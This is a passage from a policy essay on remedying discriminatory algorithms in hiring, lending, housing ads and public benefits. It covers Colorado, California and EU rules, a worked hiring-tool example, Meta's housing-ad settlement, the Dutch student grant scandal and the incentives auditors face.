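Algorithms also make the rest of the claim easier to test. An investigator with access to a model can run thousands of applications through it and compare the results by race or sex, whereas a manager may judge identical CVs differently depending on the time of day. The employer must then justify specific factors and weights instead of a manager's overall impression. A developer can also produce a fairer alternative by removing a factor, retraining the model and measuring the difference, which is impossible with a manager's mind. Kim and Eisler also reject the complaint that complex models are "black boxes", because human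 minds are opaque too and disparate impact law was written to judge decisions by their results. An employer that can't explain its model will find it harder to show that the model is job-related.

Kim and Eisler are persuasive about how to prove a disparity, but an algorithm is often less uniform than they suggest. Employers that license the same tool can set different cut-off scores, and vendors update their models. By the time a case reaches court, the vendor may not have kept the version that rejected the applicant.

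Kim and Eisler argue that few of these lawsuits have succeeded because applicants often don't know an algorithm has screened them, and see only their own result. The man who sued Workday had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and been rejected for all of them, once in less than an hour. In another case, iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the EEOC that its software automatically rejected older applicants. According to the EEOC's complaint, one applicant discovered this by applying again with a later date of birth. Reapplying this way can reveal a rule about age, but a single applicant could not use it to find a disparity that appears only across thousands of decisions.

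To supply the missing information, Kim and Eisler propose three reforms. Testers could send in fictitious applications and sue over what they find, companies would report outcomes by protected group, and regulators could demand aggregate results without seeing source code. Two of these would place new duties on companies, so the argument supports leaving only the correction, not the measurement, to existing law. That works only if someone can enforce the law in time against the company able to make the correction.

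### Before the harm or after a complaint

Discrimination lawsuits are slow. The claim against Workday began in 2023, and the judge did not provisionally approve the collective action until May 2025. In the earlier example, a hiring tool screens 2,000 applicants every six months and advances 200 fewer women than men. Over two years of litigation, the gap would grow to 800 people. A court can order an employer to stop using a tool during a case, but the applicant would need strong evidence at a stage when the company still holds most of it.

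Sector regulators can act sooner because they don't have to wait for a complaint. Colorado already requires some insurers to have procedures for correcting unfair discrimination detected by the state Division of Insurance's tests. A 2024 federal rule under the Affordable Care Act required hospitals to identify patient care tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A new state duty to mitigate would repeat much of the federal duty for these tools.

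But sector rules often cover only part of the problem. The hospital software that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race as an input, so the specific duty to look for tools and reduce their risks would not have covered it. The general ban on discrimination still applied, but no one could enforce it until someone noticed the disparity. Hiring has even less advance supervision. Outside a few places such as New York City, no regulator routinely requires employers to test their tools, and the EEOC mostly investigates complaints.

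### Reaching the developer

Existing law often applies more easily to the company that makes the decision than to the one that built the model. Title VII covers employers, employment agencies and unions, so it covers a software vendor only if the vendor acts as one of these or as an employer's agent. In 2024 the court in *Mobley* let disparate impact claims against Workday proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent, but the court decided only that the case could continue, and other courts may disagree.

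A vendor with a strong market position may also use its contract to make an employer reimburse it for any damages it has to pay. The vendor then has little financial reason to correct its model, although it may be the only company able to do so.

The Colorado General Assembly addressed both problems in the 2026 act. Developers and deployers can each be liable when an automated decision breaks the state's discrimination laws, and the court divides responsibility by fault. Suppose a rejected applicant wins $100,000, and the court finds the vendor 70 per cent at fault for training its model badly and the employer 30 per cent at fault for setting an extreme cut-off. The vendor's share is $70,000. A contract that makes the employer reimburse that amount is void, though the vendor can insure against the loss.

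The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. If an employer uses a tool meant for scheduling shifts to choose whom to promote, the employer is responsible. A developer that has given its customers the required documentation can then also enforce any promise by the employer to reimburse it.

These rules give each company a reason to correct the problems it controls, without creating a second procedure. But they apply only when someone brings a claim of unlawful discrimination, so they cannot divide fault for a disparity that nobody detects.

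### Whether anyone enforces existing law

An overlapping duty is a burden only if officials or private claimants enforce both duties. In the United States, the EEOC, the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission have retreated from disparate impact. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also told its examiners to stop looking for it. A lender may therefore still face regular examinations that no longer cover the disparities a remedy law would address.

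States have filled part of the gap. In July 2025, Massachusetts obtained a $2.5 million settlement from the student lender Earnest after alleging that the company had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to introduce testing and internal controls, so existing law produced something close to a remedy step. Cozen O'Connor's *Democratic AGs Urge CFPB to Retain Rules Preventing Credit Discrimination* reports that 21 state attorneys general opposed the CFPB's change to its lending rule, but their ability to act without federal help depends on each state's law and budget. A new duty may add little in a state with an active enforcer, but it may be the only rule that anyone applies in other states.

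### California's use of a company's own tests

California has connected testing to action without adding a separate duty to correct. Its regulations on automated employment decisions took effect on 1 October 2025. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) presents them as explaining how existing discrimination law applies to automated systems.

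Under the regulations, evidence of anti-bias testing, or a lack of it, is relevant to both a discrimination claim and the employer's defence. A court can consider the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and "the response to the results", so the employer's reaction to a finding can be part of the case.

Suppose three employers use tools that give women an impact ratio of 0.6. The first tests its tool, finds the cause and corrects it. The second tests its tool, files the results and changes nothing. The third never tests. If rejected applicants sue, the first employer can use its response in its defence. The applicants can use the second employer's inaction and the third's failure to test against them, so the third gains nothing by staying ignorant. Employers therefore have less reason to avoid testing than they would if a duty to act applied only after a test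 found a disparity.

The anti-bias testing clause in California's AI employment regulations makes testing useful in court but sets no penalty for failing to test. *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, the law firm Littler's analysis by Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, overstates the clause by listing testing among the requirements. The clause also doesn't specify how much weight a good response to the results deserves, so an employer can't know whether a partial correction will protect it. Employers must keep data from their automated systems for four years, which makes evidence more likely to survive until a lawsuit.

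California's approach still depends on someone bringing a claim, and it leaves vendors' liability uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025) notes that the regulators left the extent of developers' liability to the state legislature.

### Exempting companies that another regulator supervises

Lawmakers who want a duty to act can limit duplication in three main ways. They can treat a company as compliant if it is already under similar supervision, let one notice satisfy two laws, or let one assessment satisfy several. Colorado's two acts used all three. The table compares their exemptions and the 2024 act's rule on reusing assessments.

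| | 2024 act (never in force) | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and credit unions | Compliant if examined under AI rules at least as strict, including audits and mitigation | No general exemption |
| Insurers | Compliant if subject to the state's insurance statute and its rules | Compliant for insurance decisions, but not for hiring |
| Hospitals and other health organisations | Exempt for recommendations that a health care provider must act on and that are not high-risk | Exempt from most of the act, except for employment decisions |
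| Impact assessments | An assessment made for another law counts if it is reasonably similar in scope and effect | None required |

The Colorado General Assembly's (2024) exemption for banks was the most careful. A bank qualified only if its supervisor's published rules on high-risk AI required it to audit its systems regularly for compliance with discrimination law and to mitigate any algorithmic discrimination or foreseeable risk of it. The exemption therefore applied only where another regime already required a remedy. National banks would probably have found it harder to qualify after their examiners stopped looking for disparate impact.

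The insurance clause depends more on a company's status. Under the 2026 act, an insurer complies if it is subject to the insurance statute, whether or not the Division has set tests for its type of business. A home insurer could qualify even though the Division's current regulation covers only life, private car and health insurance. The statute provides for a period in which insurers must remedy unfair discrimination, but if the Division has set no tests for an insurer's type of business, there may be no finding of discrimination for the insurer to act on.

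The health exemption is the least convincing. It covers organisations subject to HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy and security of health information. Complying with HIPAA protects patients' records but doesn't show whether software gives equally sick patients equal care. A hospital must still tell patients in general terms that it uses advanced technologies, and must tell them more if a tool decides who gets financial assistance. Software that picks patients for extra care would need only the general notice. The exemption doesn't cover the act's section on fault and indemnity, so exempt organisations can still be liable for discrimination.

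An insurer can satisfy the 2026 act by being subject to the insurance statute, but complying with the act is no defence to a discrimination claim. That limit is sensible because a company can send every notice the act requires and still use an unlawful tool.

### One notice for two laws

Federal law already requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Colorado's 2026 act lets this notice also serve as the state notice if it contains the information the state requires. The Colorado Department of Law's draft published in August, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would accept a federal notice if it explains how applicants can learn more about the automated system and exercise their rights, and if the lender sends it within 30 days.

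The draft applies the same approach to employers that use background reports. In one example, a tool that relies on such a report picks 10 of 87 job applicants for interview. The employer must already send federal notices to the other 77, and it can add the state information to those notices instead of sending a second set.

Combining the notices may create a new legal risk for lenders. The CFPB publishes a model form, and a lender that uses it properly is protected from claims that its notice was defective. AFSA warns that lenders could lose that protection by adding Colorado's text. It asks the state to let them send the federal form unchanged, with a separate Colorado page. Lenders might then send two documents under a rule intended to produce one notice, although a standard state form, which AFSA also requests, would keep the extra cost low.

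The objection is right here, since a borrower gains nothing from getting the same explanation twice. But neither notice can replace a duty to correct a model. A borrower told that a low credit score led to the refusal would still not know that the model approves far fewer Black applicants than white ones.

### What business and consumer groups asked for

The disagreement continued at Colorado's hearing on the rules in October 2026. Crenshaw, speaking for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the interim draft went beyond the act and differed unnecessarily from federal and state laws. The Chamber wants companies to disclose only categories of data sources, such as "public records", as they do under the Colorado Privacy Act. It also objects to giving people their scores on request, because competitors or fraudsters might use the scores to work out how a model operates.

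Using the same categories in both laws would make compliance simpler, but it could defeat the purpose of the notice. Someone who learns that the data came from "public records" may not know which court or agency to ask for a correction. Consistency is a better argument for common forms and deadlines than for withholding information people need to use their rights.

The state had already accepted some of the industry's requests. AFSA credits it with adopting California's response times in the August draft, which are 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 to resolve it. In September AFSA asked the state to narrow its definition of when a system influences a decision, and to recognize that a lender may reject someone under a fixed rule, such as a minimum credit score, whatever the model predicts. According to Crenshaw, the interim draft includes both changes.

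In July, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules in *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026), their response to the state's request for suggestions before it drafted the rules. EPIC's summary lists a broader definition of the decisions covered, limits on companies' right to correct violations before facing penalties, and risk assessments before companies use a system. In October, EPIC called the draft rules a positive step but said deployers could still use them to evade responsibility.

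Businesses and consumer groups both have a point, because they are describing different parts of the law. Businesses can show overlap in notices, deadlines and access to data. Consumer groups are concerned about what companies must do to prevent harm, and the 2026 act demands little there. Neither removing nor keeping the duplicate notices would create a duty to correct a disparity.

The Colorado Privacy Act already requires companies to assess profiling that creates a foreseeable risk of unlawful disparate impact on consumers, so EPIC's request for risk assessments would partly duplicate it. But the Act's definition of a consumer excludes job applicants and employees. Lawmakers could avoid most of the duplication by accepting existing assessments and requiring new ones only for employment.

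### Two assessments in the European Union

The EU has a similar overlap. A bank that uses AI to judge whether people can repay loans will usually need a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Once the relevant part of the AI Act applies, the bank will also need a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. Both assessments cover the purpose of the system, the people at risk and the measures to protect them.

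Where the bank's data protection assessment already meets one of Article 27's requirements, the fundamental rights assessment complements it. The bank could keep one document and add the missing parts, such as how people will oversee the system and how the bank will handle complaints about discrimination.

The two laws differ in what the bank must do after the assessment. If its data protection assessment shows a high risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, the bank must consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing. The authority can give advice, order changes or ban the processing. Under Article 27, the bank only has to notify a regulator of its results. If lawmakers abolished the older data protection assessment as a duplicate, they would remove the one with the stronger requirement for a remedy.

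Overlapping laws can also conflict. A bank may need to know applicants' ethnicity to test for bias, but data protection law discourages companies from collecting sensitive data. The AI Act's 2026 amendments ease this conflict. Neither assessment fills the information gap that Kim and Eisler identify. They observe that the AI Act requires some assessments before use but does not require companies to report outcomes periodically afterwards.

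### When other oversight is enough

The objection justifies an exemption only where another regulator already requires companies to test for disparities and correct the unjustified ones, and checks that they do. Regulating an industry for privacy, safety or financial soundness isn't enough to exempt the whole industry. The written conditions in Colorado's 2024 exemption for banks were right, but they depended on what a supervisor's rules required, and a supervisor can stop enforcing a rule without repealing it.

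A life insurer in Colorado could reasonably qualify for an exemption once the Division has final tests in place and reviews the results. Most employers could not, because nobody examines their tools until an applicant complains. A national bank's case for an exemption was stronger before July 2025 than it is now. An exemption must therefore end automatically when the other regulator stops checking, or the company will face neither that oversight nor the duty to act.

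## What the duty asks of companies that build and use the systems

No regulator examines most employers' hiring tools, so most employers would themselves have to carry out a duty to remedy, usually with help from the company that built the tool. The work has eight steps. Each needs someone with the authority to take it, and records that let someone else check it later.

| Step | Who needs authority | What the company must keep |
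|---|---|---|
| Confirm the finding | An analyst with access to all applications | Applications, scores, cut-offs, outcomes and applicants' demographic data |
| Find the cause | Engineers who can run and alter the model | The version that made the decisions, and its inputs |
| Decide whether the practice is justified | The head of the department that is hiring, with legal advice | Evidence linking scores to job performance |
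| Search for alternatives | Engineers with time and a budget | Every candidate they tested, with its results |
| Choose, and record the reasons | A named senior manager | The options, the evidence and any disagreement |
| Change or withdraw the system | The same manager, with the power to switch it off | The date, the new version and the fallback procedure |
| Retest | An analyst who did not build the replacement | Results for new applicants in every group |
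| Deal with people already affected | A manager with a budget for interviews or payments | Contact details and the original decisions |

The analyst and the engineers can do good work and still change nothing if nobody above them can suspend the tool. That power should not rest with a manager whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly.

### Confirming a disparity and finding its cause

The employer in the following example is invented. It licenses a screening tool from a vendor, and over six months the tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 204 of 1,000 women to interview:

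- selection rate for men: 300 / 1,000 = 0.3
- selection rate for women: 204 / 1,000 = 0.204
- impact ratio for women: 0.204 / 0.3 = 0.68

The analyst can quickly rule out chance. If sex made no difference to applicants' prospects, a gap this large would appear in only about one in a million batches of applications.

The analyst also has to check that the total does not combine different jobs. Suppose the applicants had been competing for two:

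| | Men advanced | Women advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | 250 of 500 | 130 of 260 |
| Job B | 50 of 500 | 74 of 740 |
| Total | 300 of 1,000 | 204 of 1,000 |

The tool would then advance half of each sex for Job A and a tenth of each sex for Job B. The overall ratio would still be 0.68, but only because more women applied for the job that was harder to get. Changing the tool would not help. In this example, however, all 2,000 people applied for the same job, so something else must explain the disparity.

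The vendor's engineers look for one by rescoring the same applications, removing one factor at a time. They should also try different cut-off scores, because a tool can rank men and women similarly in the middle of the range and very differently at the top. Suppose they trace most of the gap to a penalty for breaks in employment.

The employer must now decide whether the penalty is justified, which takes evidence that people with employment breaks do the job less well. The way it measures performance can determine the answer. If it counts months of unbroken service, anyone who took parental leave will look like a poor hire, and the penalty will seem to predict performance only because the measure also counts breaks against people. Suppose the employer instead measures the quality of people's work and finds no connection with breaks. It then has no good reason to keep the penalty, so it asks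 the vendor to search for an alternative.

### What the employer must show before it switches

The vendor's best candidate drops the penalty and gives more weight to a work test that applicants already take. On the same 2,000 applications, it advances 280 men and 238 women, an impact ratio of 0.85. The two tools agree about most people:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Both tools advance | 265 | 178 |
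| Only the first tool advances | 35 | 26 |
| Only the replacement advances | 15 | 60 |

None of these figures measures whether the replacement picks people who can do the job. To check that, the employer can start with the people it has already hired. Suppose it hired 100 of those the first tool advanced, and 80 of them did well. The replacement would have advanced 90 of the 100, including 73 who did well, so the success rate would have been 81 per cent instead of 80. That is reassuring but incomplete, because the comparison covers only people who got past the first tool and leaves out the 75 whom only the replacement would advance.

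The employer can fill the gap with a trial in which it runs both tools on its next batch of applications and interviews everyone either tool advances, without telling the interviewers which tool chose whom. It then compares the people only one tool picked, since the tools agree on the rest. In a batch like this one, it would compare 61 people with 75. If about half of them did well at interview, the margin of error on the difference would be about 17 percentage points either way, so the employer could detect only a large loss of quality. Before the trial, it should decide how much loss it would accept and how many batches it will wait for. Interviews are also only a stand-in for job performance, which the employer will not be able to measure for months.

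The trial reduces the disparity while it runs. In a similar batch, 315 men and 264 women would get interviews, a ratio of 0.84, and the employer would pay for 75 more interviews than before.

If the employer switches, the manager's written reasons should state that the ratio improved partly because fewer men advanced. The replacement advances 34 more women and 20 fewer men. If it had still advanced 300 men, the 238 women would have given a ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. Advancing fewer men may be right if the old penalty had favoured some of them for no good reason, but a later reader should be able to see how much of the improvement came from giving one group more chances and how much from giving the other fewer.

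The ratio of 0.85 is also an estimate. With 2,000 applications, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.73 to 0.99, so the employer, like Amsterdam, has to retest with new applicants and check every group.

### Why 36 women are not a list of victims

Four-fifths of the men's total is 240, so the first tool fell 36 women short of a 0.8 ratio (0.8 × 300 − 204 = 36). That shortfall alone does not establish that the tool wronged 36 women or that the employer owes them something.

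But the number depends on the benchmark. Equal selection rates would have required another 96 women, and the replacement advances another 34. The four-fifths rule is meant to flag a possible problem, not to measure what an employer owes.

The figure also does not identify individuals. The first tool rejected 796 women, and the replacement would advance 60 of them. It would also advance 15 men whom the first tool rejected, some of whom probably lost out because of the same penalty, but no measure of the disparity between men and women counts these men as harmed. The list of 75 people is itself only a best guess, because a different model of equal quality would produce a different list. Not everyone who missed an interview would have been hired, either. If the employer hires one in five of the people it interviews, 60 missed interviews amount to about 12 missed jobs.

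The employer could still invite all 75 of these people to interview for the next suitable vacancy. Including the men bases the remedy on the faulty penalty and not on sex, which lowers the risk of a disparate treatment claim. For the same reason, the 61 people whom only the first tool advanced should keep their interviews and any offers. The employer would need a firmer finding before paying compensation.

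All of this requires the employer to have kept the rejected applications and to know applicants' sex and race, which it needs to measure the disparity. It can ask for this information on a separate, voluntary form and store the answers where neither the model nor the hiring managers can access them. Some applicants will decline to answer, so the analyst should report how many answers are missing.

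### Dividing the work between the vendor and the employer

Neither company can complete the steps alone, because the employer sees the outcomes and the vendor controls the model. The vendor may not see a problem if the tool's ratio across all its customers is 0.9. In that case, this employer's 0.68 could come from a high cut-off or an unusual job.

The two companies therefore need to agree on several things before anyone finds a disparity:

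- The employer tells the vendor its cut-off and shares outcome data that does not identify applicants.
- The vendor keeps every version of the model it has used on the employer's applicants and rescores old applications on request.
- Each company reports a significant disparity to the other within a fixed number of days, and the vendor warns other customers with the same version.
- The vendor delivers an explanation of the cause, and tested alternatives, by a deadline.
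- The employer can suspend the tool without paying for the time it is switched off.
- The contract specifies who pays for retraining, extra interviews and redress.

A large employer might negotiate these terms, but a small one will usually have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Lawmakers could protect small firms by making some of the terms compulsory, much as Colorado's 2026 act already voids contracts that shift a vendor's share of the blame to its customer.

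Little published evidence shows what these steps cost a private employer. Hays and colleagues' estimate of $165 for a search covers only computing, and the lender's estimate of over $200,000 under Colorado's act does not include correcting a model. Better evidence comes from two large organisations that had to correct real systems.

### Meta's housing ads

Advertisers on Facebook are in much the same position as the employer. They choose a target audience, but Meta's software decides which of its members see the ad. In June 2022 the US Justice Department alleged that this software produced differences by sex and race in who saw housing ads, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. Under the department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what became its Variance Reduction System. The penalty was the largest the Act allowed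 at the time, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

The system compares an ad's eligible audience with its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's choices and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, with more weight for people who see more ads. The actual audience is the people who saw the ad being measured. Variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's shares of the two audiences. If men make up 45 per cent of the eligible audience but receive 38 per cent of an ad's showings, and women make up 55 per cent but receive 62, the variance is (7 + 7) / 2 = 7 per cent.

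Meta and the government agreed on targets for the share of housing ads that had to stay within a variance of 10 per cent, and the share that had to stay within 5 per cent. A letter to the court (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023) lists the targets, which rose in three stages during 2023. The table gives the first and last targets for ads shown more than 1,000 times, with the results the outside reviewer later confirmed.

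| Share of ads within the limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta had to report its results every four months to the government and to a reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid with the government's consent. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain the likely cause and how it would respond. Two misses in a row could start a dispute process that ended in court. The settlement also required Meta to train seven groups of staff in fair housing law, from the leaders of its advertising business to the engineers who choose the model's inputs, which suggests how many people in a large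 company can affect a disparity.

Meta does not record users' race, so it estimated race from surnames and postal areas, and assigned a person to a group if the estimated probability was at least 50 per cent. It also added random noise to the totals to protect privacy. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) tested the calculation on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to the threshold, which Guidehouse accepted as standard practice. A company that estimates race should still record the method it chose, because another reasonable method could produce a different result.

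Guidehouse repeated Meta's arithmetic and got the same answers, but it worked from totals that Meta supplied. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside by buying ads. They ran two copies of each ad, each for 24 hours on a $20 budget, and labelled one copy as a housing ad so that Meta would apply the correction. The ads were actually for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, not housing, and Meta's software was likely to show some of them mainly to one group.

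The correction worked by the settlement's measure. In all 18 pairs of ads that tested for race, the variance was above 10 per cent without the correction and below 10 per cent with it. Variance by sex was already below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 pairs, so there was less to correct. The researchers could not see the make-up of the eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average audience of the corrected ads, which would tend to make the correction look more accurate than it was.

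The improvement raised advertisers' costs. Meta's software holds an auction for each chance to show someone an ad, and the correction changes the bid it makes on the advertiser's behalf. On average, the corrected ads reached 9.82 per cent fewer people, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02 per cent. Meta did not tell advertisers how the correction had changed their bids or costs, which is a good reason for a contract to specify who pays.

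Some of the equality also came from showing ads to fewer people in both groups. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, the correction reduced the number of people reached in each group. Imana and colleagues tried an alternative that splits an ad's budget, and it reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did. The loss therefore came from Meta's design, and the disparity could have been reduced without it.

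The targets also had gaps. They counted showings rather than people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as balanced. They also gave every ad equal weight. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that the largest 19 per cent of ads could account for 79 per cent of all showings. Meta could in theory have met its 81 per cent target for race while leaving all of these largest ads uncorrected, although nobody has shown that it did.

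Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that the reviewer had confirmed its compliance and that it planned to extend the system. It later did so voluntarily for job and credit ads, which had no agreed targets. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as a housing ad, 43 to 44 per cent of its showings went to Black users. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55 to 60 per cent, close to the 60 to 65 per cent with no correction. The researchers tested only one ad on three audiences, but the results suggest that the binding targets made a difference.

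The settlement bound Meta only until 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no verification of results after August 2024. Unless the parties extended the term, Meta can now change or remove the system as long as it complies with the Fair Housing Act. The settlement also gave nothing to people who had missed housing ads before the correction. Nobody could have identified them, because no record shows who would have seen an ad under a fairer system.

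### The Dutch student grant checks

The Dutch government could identify the people affected by its system, and it is paying them. DUO, the agency that runs student finance, gives larger grants to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it looked for students who falsely claimed to have moved out. A simple formula gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, were in vocational education or lived close to their parents. Staff used the scores to choose whom to investigate, and contractors visited those students' homes. DUO then decided whether to reclaim the grant and impose a fine.

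In June 2023 journalists reported that the checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background. The education minister stopped the selection process at once and replaced it with random checks. The accountancy firm PwC and the non-profit Algorithm Audit then each carried out an investigation.

DUO held no data on students' ethnic background, so Algorithm Audit obtained totals from the national statistics office. The office counted how many students had a non-European migration background for each combination of education, age and distance from parents. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld any below ten, so the auditors never learned any individual's background. The results appear in a minister's letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Studiefinanciering* (2024). The formula labelled students with a non-European background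 as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff then picked them for home visits six times as often.

Most of the disparity therefore arose after the formula had assigned the risk scores. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that even among students with low risk scores, those with a migration background were 1.8 times as likely to get a visit. The investigators found no sign that individual officials had acted deliberately. One possible cause was the staff's instructions, which exempted student housing from visits. An audit of the formula alone would have missed this disparity, so an employer whose managers can overrule a screening tool should audit their decisions as well.

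Companies that can't get such totals have a weaker option, which is to use software that sorts people, without any demographic data, into clusters that the system treats differently. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) repeated the audit this way in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. For 2014, the software found a cluster of 35,042 students, half of them rated high risk, and another of 56,354, with 3 per cent rated high risk. The national totals then suggested that 41 per cent of the first cluster and 10 per cent of the second had a non-European background. The software can direct an analyst to the people a system treats worst, but the researchers still needed outside data to learn which protected group those people belonged to.

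The formula was also not justified. Random samples of students that DUO checked in 2014 and 2017 showed that age and type of education did not adequately predict misuse. Distance from parents had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. The agency could have discovered this years before journalists exposed the problem. The Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had never evaluated the formula, according to the technology publication Computable. The minister conceded that DUO and the ministry had not responded adequately to earlier warnings. A state commission also found that DUO had not sufficiently investigated the alternatives, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. The commission recommended random checks, or checking everyone.

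In October 2024 a court threw out one student's penalty because the evidence came from a discriminatory selection process. The minister expected other courts to agree, and in November decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that the process had produced since 2012. In April 2026 the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap accepted in a second letter, *Studiefinanciering* (2026), that the state was also liable for the harm these fines and demands had caused.

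| Group | People | What the government offers |
|---|---|---|
| Fined or told to repay, 2012–2023 | About 10,000 | The money back, over €47 million in total, plus €2,000 each and interest |
| Visited but not penalised, 2012–2023 | About 12,000 | €500 each |
| Visited during trials, 2009–2012 | Up to 4,000 | €500 or €2,000, if they come forward |

Students who had to pay can reject the €2,000 and ask for an individual assessment, but they then lose the fixed offer and may receive less. The government has set aside €4 million for independent legal help. DUO will handle the claims, although some students doubted it would be objective.

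The scheme pays everyone who went through the faulty process, so DUO doesn't need to know any student's ethnicity or work out who would have escaped a visit under a fair system. Some students who had misused the grant will therefore also get money. The minister accepted this because the government had obtained its evidence unlawfully and could no longer collect any other.

An employer would find this harder to copy. DUO knew exactly how much it had taken from each penalised student, while a rejected applicant has lost only a chance of being hired. Paying everyone would also cost much more in proportion to the harm. In the invented example, paying €500 to each of the 1,496 people the first tool rejected would cost €748,000, though the replacement tool would have advanced only 75 of them.

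Administration accounts for about €54 million of the €141 million Dutch bill. Reversing the penalties will cost €14 million in administration on top of the €47 million refunded, and the compensation scheme will cost about €80 million, roughly half of it for administration. The ministry does not expect to finish until 2030. DUO might have avoided part of this expense if it had tested its formula against the random checks of 2014, though that would have come too late for cases from earlier years.

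## What the duty asks of auditors

A company that has to correct a disparity has a reason to claim success early, and IBM's own figures for its corrected face-analysis software were much better than those outside researchers measured. A remedy duty therefore needs an independent check, which would give auditors a much larger job than New York City's law does. *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), the slides from the city's briefing on that law when it was new, lists an audit's contents as "minimum calculations" of rates and impact ratios. An auditor who examined the invented employer's screening tool would have nothing more to do after reporting an impact ratio of 0.68 for women.

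If the finding has consequences, the auditor may also have to judge whether 0.68 matters, recommend a correction, and return to check whether it worked. Each task brings its own conflict of interest. The client pays for the judgement, and a harsh one now means replacing its model and holding extra interviews, as well as bad publicity. An auditor that also sells repairs has the opposite temptation, to find problems its own consultants can fix. And if the auditor designed the correction, it has to assess its own work when it returns.

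Some invented figures show how a remedy duty adds to the first of these pressures. An auditor has ten clients, each worth $100,000 in fees over the next five years, and loses all of them if a regulator catches it being lenient. Leniency pays until the chance of being caught reaches a break-even point:

break-even chance = (chance that the client leaves × $100,000) / $1,000,000

The break-even chance is 2 per cent if one client in five would leave after a harsh finding, and rises to 8 per cent if a duty to correct the system makes four in five leave. Many auditors would be honest anyway, but a stricter duty on companies calls for closer supervision of their auditors.

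### Auditors in New York's first six months

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) sent 42 invitations and interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023, just after New York began enforcing its law. The large consultancies that audit online platforms had not yet entered this market. The interviews are good evidence of the pressures auditors faced early on, but not of how often auditors gave in.

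Auditors often had trouble getting data. The law placed its duties on employers, but vendors often held the records, and non-disclosure agreements between the two could prevent auditors from seeing them. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Some clients released little data until the first results suggested a problem. Others had never recorded applicants' race or sex and concluded that their tools could not be biased. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the US population is.

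The city also gave little guidance on which records to use. A dishonest auditor, one interviewee said, could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Suppose the invented employer's six months of results differed between the two quarters:

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three months | 150 of 500 | 80 of 500 | 0.53 |
| Last three months | 150 of 500 | 124 of 500 | 0.83 |
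| Whole period | 300 of 1,000 | 204 of 1,000 | 0.68 |

An auditor who used only "the most recent quarter" would report a ratio of 0.83. Under New York's law, that choice makes a published table look better, but it would also mean that a duty triggered by a ratio below 0.8 would not apply. The rules therefore have to set the period and the sample before anyone sees the results.

The people Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared clients for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on reducing disparities, and some certified that an audit had been done properly. Several did more than one of these. Two interviewees thought that auditors must never give advice, and would not call themselves auditors because they sold it. They also said that broader consulting was more lucrative than helping with audits. Another found that they had to work closely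 with clients on their data before they could do a good audit. That is reasonable, since many of New York's published audits had missing data, but an auditor who has organised a client's records is badly placed to criticise them. Some employers even treated another department of the same company as independent.

### Audits that met the standard and still fell short

A detailed professional standard would settle some of these disputes, but it can also give weak audits more authority. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* examines ASB 018, a standard for probabilistic genotyping software, which US crime laboratories use to estimate how strongly a DNA sample from a crime scene points to a particular person. Each laboratory has to test the software before using it in real cases, mainly to establish which kinds of sample it can handle reliably. The paper treats these tests as audits, although laboratories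 run them on software they want to use.

The researchers studied all five reports they could find in a public repository. The reports came from four laboratories, dated from 2016 to 2024, and covered versions of one program, STRmix. The researchers read each of the standard's requirements as permissively as possible and found that all five reports could pass. Three of the five predated the standard, which suggests that laboratories could comply with it without changing much. They then compared the reports with what the standard was supposed to achieve.

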